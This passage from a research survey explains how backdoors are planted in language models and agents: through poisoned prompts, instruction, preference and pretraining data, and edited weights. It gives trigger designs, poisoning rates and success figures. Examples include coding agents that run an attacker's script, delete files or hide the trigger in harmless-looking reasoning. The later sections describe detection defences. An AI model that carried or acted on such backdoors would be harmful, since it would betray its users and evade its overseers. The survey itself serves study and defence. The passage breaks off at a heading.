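A backdoor needs little of a prompt's capacity. A single prompt vector was enough for a 99% attack success rate on film reviews, and one prompt of 20 vectors held five backdoors, one for each label of SST-5.

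The attacker's main difficulty is matching the victim's task. When Du and colleagues trained a prompt on Enron and used it on Ling-Spam, another email collection, the models let through at least 99% of spam containing the trigger. But accuracy was only 52% to 76%, depending on the model, compared with almost 100% for a prompt trained on Ling-Spam. When a prompt trained on SST-2 was used on longer film reviews, the attack succeeded 97.6% of the time with T5 but only 31.1% with RoBERTa.

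A realistic attacker would therefore upload a prompt for a popular task and hope that people load it without checking. Du and colleagues point to OpenPrompt, a toolkit that lets users load prompts trained by others. The model itself is clean, so the victim only has to train a new prompt on trustworthy data to remove the backdoor completely.

### A different trigger for each input

Cai, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *BadPrompt*, consider an attack by a company that receives a small dataset from a customer and returns a model with a learned prompt. The company starts from a clean RoBERTa-large, but its training can change both the prompt and the model's weights, so the backdoor may not be confined to the prompt.

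Four of the five datasets had only 32 training examples, which is a problem for the attacker too. Ten poisoned examples would be 31% of the data, enough to ruin the model's performance on normal inputs. Two earlier attacks, poisoning a single embedding and substituting learned synonyms, had very high success rates in this setting but left accuracy at around 50% on tasks with two labels, no better than guessing.

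BadPrompt deals with this by choosing its triggers carefully:

1. Train a clean model on the customer's data.
2. Take random combinations of words from texts with the target label, and keep those that the clean model most confidently assigns to that label.
3. Discard candidates whose vectors are close to those of texts with other labels, since these would disturb normal predictions.
4. For each text to be poisoned, choose the candidate that suits it best.

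For the last step, the program learns a vector u that scores every pairing of a text and a trigger. The probability of choosing trigger i for text j is

$$\alpha_i^{(j)} = \frac{\exp\big((e_i \oplus e_j) \cdot u\big)}{\sum_k \exp\big((e_k \oplus e_j) \cdot u\big)}$$

where e_i and e_j are the embeddings of the trigger and the text, ⊕ joins them end to end, and k runs over all the candidates. Gradient descent can't adjust an all-or-nothing choice, so during training the program uses a weighted blend of the candidates' embeddings.

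The table gives clean accuracy and attack success for two ways of learning the prompt, DART and P-tuning.

| Dataset | DART, accuracy | DART, success | P-tuning, accuracy | P-tuning, success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 92.0% | 97.1% | 92.2% | 99.2% |
| Film reviews (MR) | 87.2% | 97.1% | 85.0% | 98.1% |
| Customer reviews | 90.6% | 94.6% | 89.5% | 95.9% |
| Subjective or objective sentences | 90.3% | 97.3% | 89.8% | 97.5% |
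| Types of question | 85.5% | 89.4% | 86.0% | 90.4% |

Cai and colleagues write that two poisoned examples were enough for an attack success rate above 97% on three datasets, including customer reviews, but their table gives 94.6% on customer reviews for the same prompt method. Choosing a trigger for each text helped much more on some datasets than on others. With DART, using the single best candidate trigger for every text lowered the success rate on MR from 97.1% to 72.0% but made almost no difference on SST-2.

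Some of this success may not come from the backdoor. The triggers are words that a clean model already links with the target label, so adding them to a lukewarm review could change its prediction without any poisoning. The attack also assumes that the customer uses the model unchanged. When Mei and colleagues retrained BadPrompt's models on clean data for three tasks, the attack's success rate was between 49% and 66%.

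### The prompt's wording as the trigger

*Prompt as Triggers for Backdoor Attack* (Zhao, Wen and colleagues, 2023) presents ProAttack, which uses the prompt itself as the trigger, without odd words or wrong labels. The attacker writes two prompts for the same task, then uses one with some of the examples that have the target label and the other with all the remaining examples. In a spam dataset, "What kind of email is this?" might appear only with legitimate emails, while "Classify this message" appears with both kinds, so the model learns to associate the first prompt with "not spam".

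In tests using BERT and full datasets, the attack succeeded at least 99% of the time on film reviews, offensive language and news topics. Clean accuracy on film reviews was 91.7%, compared with 91.6% for an untampered model trained with prompts.

The few-shot results are less clear-cut. Zhao and colleagues used 16 examples per class, or 24 for offensive language, and tested four models, including the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo. The attack's success rate ranged from 83.5% to 100% across five datasets. This table shows the results for BERT-large on film reviews, with 32 training examples. An untampered prompt-based model had an accuracy of 88.1%.

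| Poisoned examples | Share of the training data | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6% | 12.8% | 88.3% |
| 4 | 13% | 41.1% | 81.9% |
| 6 | 19% | 84.2% | 84.0% |
| 8 | 25% | 96.5% | 81.1% |
| 10 | 31% | 99.6% | 80.4% |

The backdoor therefore lowers accuracy by about seven points once it works reliably. The backdoored models often beat clean models trained without prompts, as Zhao and colleagues stress, but models trained that way do badly on so little data. With GPT-Neo, six poisoned examples gave attack success above 95% on four of the five datasets. The paper's text counts the film review set MR among the four, but its table gives only 63.8% there. In a dataset of 32, six examples make up more than a third of the target class.

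Xie and colleagues found that ordinary variations of the prompt also activate the backdoor, which is a bigger problem for the attacker. They measured how often the model labelled negative film reviews as positive with each prompt.

| Prompt | Clean model | Backdoored model |
|---|---|---|
| "What is the sentiment of the following sentence?" (the trigger) | 11.2% | 99.8% |
| "What is the sentiment of the sentence?" | 11.0% | 99.0% |
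| "Analyze the sentiment of the following sentence" | 10.8% | 96.6% |
| "The sentiment of the following sentence?" | 10.8% | 93.9% |
| "Is the sentiment of the following sentence" | 6.4% | 77.5% |

Users could naturally type any of these, so they would soon find that the model labels nearly everything positive. Yang and colleagues added correctly labelled texts containing only part of the trigger, which reduced false activation to below 15% when the attacker poisoned up to 5% of the target class. But at poisoning rates between 0.5% and 2%, the attack's success rate fell to about 20%.

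Xie and colleagues' own attack makes the model rely more on the trigger by poisoning the examples whose other words help least in predicting the target label. For each text with that label, they take a clean model's score for the label and subtract its average score for the other labels. They add the trigger to the texts with the smallest difference. They also use a language model to propose prompts, then select those that push predictions furthest towards the target label. They report high success at low poisoning rates, with few false activations.

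### Later versions of ProAttack

Luu Anh Tuan's group at Nanyang Technological University (NTU) in Singapore extended ProAttack in a 2025 journal paper. In one new test, a model had to summarise radiology reports. When the request used the trigger wording, the backdoored model wrongly answered "no treatment needed" 78% to 81% of the time, according to NTU's *Sneakier way to induce AI models into giving wrong answers* (2025).

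Help Net Security's *A nearly undetectable LLM attack needs only a handful of poisoned samples* (March 2026) describes tests of four existing defences, none of which worked consistently. A single result can mislead, as the original paper had already shown. Rewriting every input in a fixed sentence structure cut the attack's success rate on news topics from 99.0% to 21.2% with the large BERT model, although accuracy also fell by 14 points. On offensive language, the same defence left the success rate at 98.7%.

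The group's own defence is to train fewer parameters. LoRA, a common way to adapt large models with less computing power, freezes each weight matrix and learns a small correction to it. The correction is the product of two narrow matrices, whose width is called the rank. For a 768 by 768 matrix, a rank-4 correction has 6,144 parameters instead of 589,824. Help Net Security reports that low ranks greatly reduced ProAttack's success and largely preserved accuracy, but success rose again at higher ranks. Training only a soft prompt gave similar protection.

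That seems to contradict PPT, in which a single soft vector could hold a backdoor. The difference is probably due to the labels. PPT's poisoned examples have wrong labels, so the prompt can fit them only by learning the trigger. Because ProAttack's examples are correctly labelled, a model with little spare capacity can ignore the trigger. The researchers say their defence needs more testing against attacks with wrong labels. It also would not help against a poisoned encoder, because updating fewer weights leaves more of the backdoor intact.

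ProAttack's first author, Zhao Shuai, told Help Net Security that people often use shared prompt templates, and that an attacker could tamper with the prompts in open datasets. This gets the backdoor into the model, but someone still has to use the trigger prompt. A spammer can't do so against a spam filter, because the company writes the prompt and the spammer writes only the email. If the company used the trigger prompt for all its mail, the filter would pass almost everything and fail its first test. The attack makes more sense where many people phrase their own requests, as hospital staff might when they ask for a summary. Some of them would then use the trigger prompt by accident and get wrong answers without any attacker present.

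### The threat model

| | Backdoor in the encoder | Backdoor in the learned prompt | Prompt wording as the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker controls | The encoder's weights until publication | The prompt and its training data; in BadPrompt, also the model's weights | The prompts attached to some training examples, but not the labels |
| What the attacker knows | The encoder, but not the victim's task or prompt | The model, the task, and the victim's data or something very similar | The task and which examples have the target label |
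| What the victim does afterwards | Trains with a prompt on clean data and deploys the model | Loads the prompt or the finished model and uses it unchanged | Trains on the data and deploys the model |
| Where a defender could look | The weights, and the output at the blank when a text contains rare words | The prompt's origin, and its predictions compared with those of a newly trained prompt | Prompts that appear with only one label in the training data |

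If the dataset records which prompt goes with each example, an auditor can easily check for ProAttack by grouping the examples by prompt and counting the labels in each group. In a balanced dataset with two labels, six examples that share a prompt would all have the target label by chance less than 2% of the time. The check is harder when a dataset contains hundreds of prompts with only one or two examples each, because many of those prompts will have a single label even without an attack.

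## How can backdoors enter instruction-tuned models and agents?

A spammer can't choose the prompt for a company's spam filter. But suppose the company also has an AI assistant that reads incoming mail, drafts replies and looks things up in the company's files. Every email becomes part of the assistant's input, so the spammer can deliver a trigger by writing to the company. A backdoor in the assistant could do far more than let spam through, because it could also affect what the assistant writes in replies and which files it looks up.

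Developers train the language model behind such an assistant in several stages. In pretraining, it learns to continue text from a vast collection of web pages. In instruction tuning, a form of fine-tuning, it learns from requests paired with good answers. Developers then often train it on people's judgments of which answers are better, and reward it for completing tasks correctly. To turn the model into an agent, they connect it to tools such as a web browser or a command line. A program called a harness carries out the actions specified in the model's output.

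### From a target label to a target behaviour

A backdoor in a classifier produces one label, but a backdoor in a chatbot can produce many different texts that serve the attacker. The chatbot might slant answers about a politician, comply with requests it would normally refuse, or add a flaw to the code it writes. A backdoored agent might run a command that gives the attacker control of the user's computer.

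Researchers have to decide which outputs count as a successful attack. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the output when the backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish. When the backdoor was meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, they had another language model judge each answer.

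A command is easier to recognise, because researchers can search the output for it. But the model may get the command slightly wrong, or the command may fail when the harness runs it. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a coding agent issued the attacker's command and how often the command worked. In one test the rates were 41.3% and 32.7%.

Clean accuracy has no single counterpart for instruction-tuned models and agents either. Researchers usually compare the model's benchmark scores with those of an untampered model and count how often the bad behaviour appears without the trigger. Even a low rate matters for an agent, since deleting one folder when the trigger is absent could expose the attack.

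### Examples and instructions in the prompt

The attacker with the least access can change only the prompt. Language models can learn a task from a few worked examples in the prompt, without any change to their weights. An attacker who supplies some of these examples can teach the model a false rule that links a trigger to an answer. Zhao Shuai's group tested this in 2024 on three classification datasets and reported an average success rate of 95% with OPT, a family of open models.

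Coding agents get many of their examples from third parties. Users can add "skills", packages of instructions, code examples and templates for a particular kind of work. *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems* (2026) considers an attacker who publishes a skill but has no access to the agent's internals. If the skill's examples contain malicious code, the agent may treat them as the proper way to do the job, copy the code into its own program and run it. It may also write the code into server configuration files, through which it could reach a company's live systems. The study starts after the agent has loaded the skill, so it doesn't measure how often an attacker would manage to get one loaded.

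Unlike the other routes, these attacks leave the model's weights unchanged, so they aren't backdoors in the strict sense. Deleting the examples or the skill removes the false rule but doesn't undo the damage the agent has already done.

### Instruction-tuning data

Instruction-tuning datasets often combine examples from many contributors, and one model learns hundreds of tasks from them. A few poisoned examples can therefore affect tasks whose data the attacker never altered. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan and colleagues (2023) attacked T5, a model that gives its answers as text. According to Souly and colleagues' account of the attack, as few as 100 poisoned examples made the model treat a chosen name or phrase as negative.

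The instruction can also be the trigger. In *Instructions as Backdoors*, Jiashu Xu and colleagues (2023) changed the instructions in the training data but not the texts or labels, much as ProAttack did with prompts for classifiers. They reported attack success rates above 90% on four datasets.

Virtual prompt injection, which Yan and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a topic as the trigger. Whenever a user raises the topic, the model answers as if the request included an extra instruction from the attacker, such as to describe a politician negatively. With 52 poisoned examples, about 0.1% of the training data, the share of negative answers to questions about Joe Biden rose from 0% to 40%. That increase could influence many readers, even though 40% would be a poor success rate for getting spam past a filter. The attack would also be hard to notice, because people expect some criticism in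 answers about politicians.

### Preference data and reinforcement learning

Developers often pay people to compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. A second model, called the reward model, learns to predict these choices, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the main model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. An attacker among these people could pick harmful answers whenever the request contains a trigger.

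Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, poisoned human preference comparisons to make a model comply with any harmful request that included the trigger. They had to poison about 5% of the comparisons, a much larger share than the instruction-tuning attacks needed, because the backdoor had to pass from the annotations through the reward model to the main model. *PoisonBench* (2024) later found that attacks also work when developers train on the comparisons directly, without a reward model.

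Reinforcement learning can also strengthen a backdoor planted earlier in training, even if the attacker has no influence on the reinforcement learning itself. Zhang (2026), in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, used poisoned fine-tuning data to teach two models, Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5, to consult an outside tool that the attacker controls. After fine-tuning, the models consulted it at most 0.2% of the time. But the tool gave correct answers, so using it earned more reward than working alone. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised this rate to 40–98% on inputs like those in training and 13–30% on new ones.

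A developer who tested such a model just before reinforcement learning would have found almost nothing wrong. The tool's answers could also give the model biases, such as a preference for a brand, that remained even when it no longer called the tool. Zhang used language models to audit for this behaviour, but only 4.5% of their alarms were correct.

### How many poisoned documents does pretraining need?

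Anyone can publish a web page that might end up in pretraining data, so this route requires no access to the developer. Researchers had assumed that the attacker must control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%, and would therefore need to publish more documents to attack larger models, which train on more text. Souly and colleagues, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption.

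They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half as much text and on twice as much. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions. They trained every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

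The trigger was meant to make the model write gibberish. Text was noticeably damaged when perplexity rose by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 or 500 it raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. They made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. An attack that required 0.1% of the largest model's 260 billion tokens would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same length.

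The number of poisoned documents needed can fairly be called "near-constant", but it lies somewhere between 100 and 250 for each model, so it could still differ between models by a factor of up to two and a half. Models of different sizes also acquired the backdoor after seeing similar numbers of poisoned documents, especially in the runs with 500, which is further evidence that the number needed varies little.

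Souly and colleagues got the same result with two other behaviours. In one experiment, they resumed the pretraining of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The model needed more poisoned examples when many of them were in the same training step, perhaps because it needs a certain number of steps to learn the behaviour.

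In the other experiment, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. For a given number of poisoned examples, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the attack's success rate. The same was true of GPT-3.5-turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service.

The researchers did not test whether the backdoors in these experiments survive realistic post-training, the stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant. When they trained Pythia on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data.

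### From poisoned web text to an agent's commands

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a backdoor attack on agents through pretraining text. The attacker can add documents to that text but doesn't know the model's design, its other data or anything about its later training. The attacker wants the agent to download and run a script from the attacker's website when it encounters a trigger. The attacker can change the script at any time, so the backdoor can serve new purposes after the agent is in use.

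They trained models with the Qwen3 architecture from scratch, at 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained each model on the same 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of which was poisoned. Each model then went through instruction tuning, training on human preferences, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks, all with clean data.

One trigger was a rare string of characters that an attacker would plant in something the agent reads. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which users at that company might type themselves. The researchers sampled 32 responses to each prompt. The widely quoted figure of about 92% is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 32 responses contained the attacker's command. The table gives this measure and the share of individual responses containing the command, both after all the training and averaged over three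 runs.

| Parameters | File path, any of 32 | File path, each response | Rare string, any of 32 | Rare string, each response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Hu and colleagues argue that the generous measure is justified because an agent meets a trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. That is reasonable for an attacker with many potential victims, but a user making a single request faces a risk of about 51% with the largest model, which is still alarming.

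The generous measure also depends on the attacker being able to reach many different prompts, because the successes are concentrated in a minority of them. In one run with the rare string, 4.0% of the largest model's responses contained the command. If every prompt had been equally likely to produce it, about 73% of prompts would have had at least one success in 32 tries, but only 20% did. Repeating a request that has already failed several times is therefore less likely to work than an average attempt.

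Clean training did little to remove the backdoor. With the file path trigger, the largest model's rate on the generous measure was 92.0% after instruction tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. Poisoning didn't noticeably lower the model's benchmark scores, and unpoisoned models never produced the attacker's command.

Average success rose with model size in every comparison, but individual runs varied widely. With the file path trigger, the three runs at 1.7 billion parameters ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%. The figures come from the more effective of two kinds of poisoned document. With the other kind, the largest model reached only 3.2% on the generous measure.

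The gap between the two triggers may partly reflect the tasks. The prompts with file paths were requests to set something up, and the published example is a request for a remote setup script, so downloading and running one is a natural response. The rare string appeared in unrelated tasks, and the researchers had excluded requests to download or install anything from those tasks. To check for false activation, they removed the rare string from its prompts, but they report no matching test of setup requests with other file paths, so it is unclear how much the model responds to the company's name and how much to the kind of request.

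### Count or share?

| | Souly and colleagues | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 0.6 to 13 billion parameters | 0.6 to 4 billion parameters |
| Clean text | More for larger models | The same for all models in the main experiment |
| Poison | 100, 250 or 500 documents | 0.1% of tokens, about 500,000 documents |
| Behaviour | Gibberish | Running an attacker's script |
| When tested | During and after pretraining | After each stage, including clean post-training |

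In the main experiment by Hu and colleagues, each model saw the same amount of clean text and the same amount of poison, and larger models were more vulnerable. Because neither amount varied, the experiment can't show whether vulnerability depends on the number of poisoned examples or on their share of the training data.

In smaller experiments, they varied the number of documents. With 250, the attack never succeeded in any of five runs. This doesn't contradict the finding by Souly and colleagues, since running a script is a more complicated behaviour than writing gibberish and the backdoor had to survive more training. The documents were also much shorter, at about 200 tokens each compared with 1,680, so it would take about 2,100 of them to match the amount of text in the 250 that Souly and colleagues used.

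With 2,500 poisoned documents, or 0.0005% of the text, the 4-billion-parameter model still ran the command for 1.4% of prompts containing the rare string, on the generous measure. With 50,000, it did so for 0.8%. A 1.7-billion-parameter model, trained on less text but with the same 50,000 poisoned documents, reached 20.8%. These results come from single runs and are too erratic to show whether the number of poisoned documents needed to backdoor an agent stays constant as models grow.

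Neither study tested models as large as those in leading products. Both also put the poison directly into the training data, so they don't show how many documents would get past a developer's filters. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, or about 0.27% of a typical public pretraining collection. That is more than either study needed, but the estimate is an upper limit for one source.

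### The supply chain of coding agents

An attacker can avoid a developer's filters by publishing a finished model. Many people run coding agents on models downloaded from public sites, often versions fine-tuned by strangers. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues warn in *Trained to betray* (2026) that poisoned datasets and poisoned copies of a model can both lead such an agent to run an attacker's code.

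Syros and colleagues, from Microsoft and Northeastern University, backdoored the 4- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3.5, which are small enough to run on ordinary hardware. The trigger was a string in a file or file name that the agent would come across during harmless work for its user. The three target behaviours were deleting the user's files, leaking the user's commands and giving the attacker remote access.

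Their poisoning rates of 25% and 50% are relative to the clean data alone. As a share of all training examples, the usual measure, the rates are about 17% and 25%. At both rates, the attack succeeded at least 85.9% of the time on tasks like those in training. In five unfamiliar software projects, it succeeded 32.7% to 63.4% of the time at the lower rate and 84.1% to 94.8% at the higher rate. Testing only on familiar tasks would therefore have greatly overstated how well the attack works in unfamiliar projects at the lower rate.

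The attacker can't choose the victim's harness, and the backdoor worked less often outside the one it was trained on. The researchers trained it on data from Claude Code, where it succeeded at least 91% of the time. In another harness, Pi, it succeeded 74% of the time for the smaller model and 77% for the larger one. In Codex, which uses a different command format, the rates were 37.3% and 63.0%. The researchers could also restrict the backdoor to Claude Code, so that someone testing the model in another harness would see nothing unusual.

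Poisoning made the models worse at coding, and the researchers used reinforcement learning to repair the damage. The table gives average scores on two coding benchmarks.

| Model and benchmark | Original | After poisoning | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, TerminalBench-Lite | 31.0 | 24.1 | 35.6 |
| 4 billion, SWE-bench Verified | 42.9 | 38.1 | 40.9 |
| 9 billion, TerminalBench-Lite | 40.9 | 35.8 | 36.5 |
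| 9 billion, SWE-bench Verified | 54.3 | 47.4 | 47.3 |

Syros and colleagues' claim that the repair recovers most or all of the loss is true of the smaller model, but the larger one hardly improved unless they left out tasks on which it ran out of time. A careful user who compared the larger model with the original would notice the difference. The repair barely changed either model's attack success rate.

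An attacker may not need to train the model. *Lazare, veni foras*, by Zeng, Severi and colleagues, describes Lazarus, a method in which the attacker edits fewer than ten neurons that normally do almost nothing. With seven edited neurons, an 8-billion-parameter agent model ran the attacker's command in at least 98.8% of tests with the trigger and in none without it. The paper calls a 27-billion-parameter model equally vulnerable, but its table gives success rates of 51.0% and 83.7%, depending on how much data the attacker used.

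The attacker needs permission to change the stored weights, which they could get through a compromised account or storage system. A company's own models are therefore at risk as well as downloaded ones. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* that Microsoft has not seen attackers use the technique.

### Backdoors in written reasoning

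Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. In experiments by Syros and colleagues, the backdoor depended on this reasoning to work in unfamiliar projects. When the poisoned examples contained no reasoning about the trigger, the backdoor's success rate in those projects fell from 94.8% to 1.0% for the smaller model and from 84.1% to zero for the larger one. On familiar tasks, the backdoor still worked 60.9% of the time in the larger model.

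If the trigger appears in a model's reasoning before the model acts on it, anyone who reads the reasoning can see evidence of the backdoor. But attackers may be able to avoid leaving this evidence. Syros and colleagues describe another 2026 study in which a poisoned model produced the attacker's chosen outputs while its reasoning looked entirely harmless.

Reasoning can also carry a backdoor from one task to another. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) poisoned 200 of 20,000 coding examples, none of which involved collecting data from websites. The model still learned to use a fake software package when writing programs to collect such data, with a 98% success rate. If the attacker had published malicious software under the package's name, users could have installed it along with the program. An auditor who checked only the training examples about websites would have missed the poisoning, just as searching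 for a film's title fails to find the concealed poisoning by Wallace and colleagues.

### The threat model

| Route | What the attacker controls | What the attacker knows | What the victim does afterwards | Where a defender could look |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Examples, instructions or skills that the model reads | What the agent is likely to load | Runs the unmodified model on the text | The origin of the text, and the agent's actions |
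| Instruction-tuning data | Some requests, answers or instructions | What users are likely to ask | Trains on the data, perhaps continues with reinforcement learning, and deploys the model | Examples that share a topic or phrase, and behaviour after each training stage |
| Preference data | Some comparisons between answers | How the annotation works | Trains a reward model or the main model on the comparisons | Annotators who often disagree with others, and the reward model's scores |
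| Pretraining text | Some public documents | Nothing about the model or its later training | Pretrains, continues with clean data and may connect the model to tools | The origin of documents, and the agent's commands |
| Published or stored weights | The weights, until publication or through unauthorised access | The model and the common harnesses | Connects the model to tools and uses it | Differences from the original weights, the written reasoning and the agent's commands |

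Defenders can block an agent's harmful actions without knowing the trigger, because every command goes through the harness. Pogorelec reports that Microsoft recommends giving agents only the permissions they need, running their code in an isolated environment, restricting their network access and having a person approve risky actions. These measures would not stop a backdoor that slants a chatbot's answers, since the harm is in the text itself.

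## How can poisoned examples be found in training data?

A company that trains its own spam filter on emails collected by someone else can read those emails, count their words and train a trial model on them before deploying the filter. If it removes the poisoned emails and trains again from a clean starting point, the new filter will have no backdoor. But the company doesn't know the trigger or the target label, or whether anyone tampered with the data at all, and it may have no emails it knows are clean.

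A method for removing poison can mistakenly discard clean examples, which may lower accuracy, or leave poisoned ones behind, which is usually worse. In *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation*, He, Xu and colleagues (2023) used a news dataset of 108,000 articles, 20% of them poisoned. They removed about 93% of the poisoned articles, but roughly 1,550 remained, and the attack on the retrained model still succeeded 99.5% of the time.

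### Activation clustering

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) proposed a method that needs no trusted data. The method assumes that the attacker can alter some training examples and their labels but doesn't control training.

Suppose a dataset contains real negative reviews and positive reviews that an attacker has relabelled as negative. The trained model gives both kinds the same label, but for different reasons. It responds to criticism in the real ones, and to praise combined with a trigger in the others. This difference should be visible in the activations, the numbers that the network's neurons produce on the way to a label. The method has six steps:

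1. Train a model on the suspect data.
2. Run every training example through the model and record the activations of the last hidden layer, just before the label.
3. Group the examples by label.
4. Reduce each example's activations to about ten numbers, because distances between points become less informative when each point has a great many coordinates.
5. Split each class into two clusters with k-means, which assigns every point to the nearer of two centres, moves each centre to the middle of its points, and repeats.
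6. Decide whether either cluster is poison.

K-means produces two clusters even when a class is clean, so the last step must determine whether either cluster is poisoned. Chen and colleagues propose three tests for this. The simplest compares the clusters' sizes, since poison usually makes up a small part of a class, while a clean class tends to split more evenly. Another uses the silhouette score, which is higher when points are much closer to their own cluster than to the other one. A high score suggests that the class really contains two groups.

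The third test is to retrain the model without one cluster and then classify the examples in that cluster. If the examples are clean, the new model should give most of them the labels they already have. If they are poisoned, the new model should assign most of them to the class they came from, because it hasn't learned the trigger. Chen and colleagues found this test the most reliable, but it requires another round of training.

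They tested the method on film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes. They copied some positive reviews, added the signature "travelerthehorse" to the end, labelled the copies negative and put them in the training set. Clustering separated the poisoned reviews from the real negative ones without error. The table shows the results of the three tests for the negative class, with and without the poison.

| Test | Poisoned class | Clean class |
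|---|---|---|
| Share of the class in each cluster | 9% and 91% | 44% and 56% |
| Silhouette score | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| Removed examples whose labels the retrained model agrees with | 5% | 100% |

The clusters contained 479 and 4,798 reviews. Chen and colleagues describe this as poisoning 10% of the class, which is correct as a percentage of the clean reviews. They listed the main topics in each cluster so that a person could check the clustering. The smaller cluster's topics included the signature and words such as "good" and "fun", which are odd in negative reviews.

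This was an easy case because every poisoned review had the same invented word in the same place. Chen and colleagues called the text experiment an initial exploration, and most of their tests used images.

### A worked size test

Suppose a class has 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, and the defender assumes that an attacker poisoned at most 15% of any class. K-means puts 99 poisoned examples and 3 clean ones in one cluster, and the other 898 examples in a second. The small cluster has 10.2% of the class, which is below the limit, so the defender deletes it. This removes all but one of the poisoned examples, along with three clean ones.

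If only 10 examples were poisoned, k-means might divide the class by some ordinary difference, such as review length. It could produce clusters of 560 and 440 with the poison hidden in one of them, and the defender would delete nothing. An attacker who poisoned 200 examples would also escape detection, because their cluster would hold 20% of the class. The defender could raise the limit to 25%, but not much further, because some clean classes in Chen and colleagues' image experiments split 70 to 30.

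Later tests on text support both worries. With 20% of the data poisoned, He and colleagues found that clustering missed at most 7.7% of the poison in film reviews but over 99% in news articles. The news attack relabelled articles as sports, one of four topics. If the topics were equally common, poison made up almost half of the sports class, so its size would not have distinguished it from the clean examples. On a question-answering dataset with sentence structure as the trigger, clustering missed 2.6% of the poison at a 20% poisoning rate, 24.7% at 10% and 99.3% at 1%.

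### Searching for the trigger's words

If the trigger is a fixed word or sentence, a defender can look for words that affect the label too strongly. After their attack on film review classifiers, Dai and Chen published a defence against it in *Mitigating backdoor attacks in LSTM-based Text Classification Systems by Backdoor Keyword Identification*. It starts with a model trained on the suspect data and gives each word in each text a score, which is the sum of two changes:

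- how much the LSTM's memory changes when it reads the word
- how much its final memory changes when the defender deletes the word

The five highest-scoring words in each text become its keywords. The defender then ranks every keyword, separately for each label, by

$$g = \bar{f} \cdot \log_{10} m \cdot \log_{10}\frac{s}{m}$$

Here f̄ is the keyword's average score, m is the number of texts with that label in which it is a keyword, and s is a constant. The second factor is zero for a word that is a keyword in only one text, which excludes one-off high scores. The third factor penalises very common words. With Dai and Chen's setting for s, the product of the second and third factors peaks when m is a tenth of the size of the dataset. The defender takes the keyword with the highest g, deletes every text that has it as a keyword, and retrains.

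Dai and Chen poisoned four datasets of film reviews, encyclopedia entries, newsgroup posts and news. They used six trigger sentences, such as "time flies like an arrow", and added 2 to 4 poisoned texts for every 100 clean ones. In all 24 cases, the method found at least 91% of the poisoned texts, and at least 90% of the texts it deleted were poisoned. On film reviews, the attack's success rate fell from at least 98% to between 9.7% and 14.7%, which is about how often a clean model misclassifies ordinary reviews.

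The method always deletes some texts, even when none are poisoned. On clean data, it removed between 0.9% and 6.9% of the texts, and accuracy on newsgroup posts fell from 81.6% to 78.6%. It also assumes there is only one backdoor. If an attacker planted two unrelated trigger sentences, deleting the texts with the top keyword would leave the other backdoor in place.

*BFClass* can find several triggers, as long as each is a single word. It uses ELECTRA, a model pretrained to spot words that another program substituted into a text. ELECTRA picks the most suspicious word in each training example, and the defender counts how often each word is picked within each label. The defender suspects a word if its count exceeds the smallest number of poisoned examples that would make it a working trigger. This threshold is higher for common words. In a set of 42,500 film reviews, ELECTRA picked the trigger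 "wrong" 334 times within one label, above its threshold of 176. It picked "the" 713 times, below its threshold of 3,679.

The defender deletes the examples in which ELECTRA picked a trigger. For other examples that contain a trigger, the defender runs the poisoned model with and without the word, and deletes the example if the label changes. This second check raised the share of poisoned examples found in a set of Yelp reviews from 72% to 95%.

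BFClass found every trigger word and flagged no other words in tests on three review datasets, each with five triggers and 5% of the examples poisoned. On the 42,500 film reviews, attack success fell from 94.9% to 16.2%, about the same as after removing exactly the poisoned examples (17.0%). Trying every word in the vocabulary, as Kurita and colleagues had suggested, also found all the triggers, but it flagged many harmless words and took 220 minutes, compared with 26 for BFClass.

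The thresholds come from experiments in which attacks succeeded at least 90% of the time. A spammer who would accept a 50% success rate could poison fewer examples and might stay below the thresholds.

### Counting words and labels

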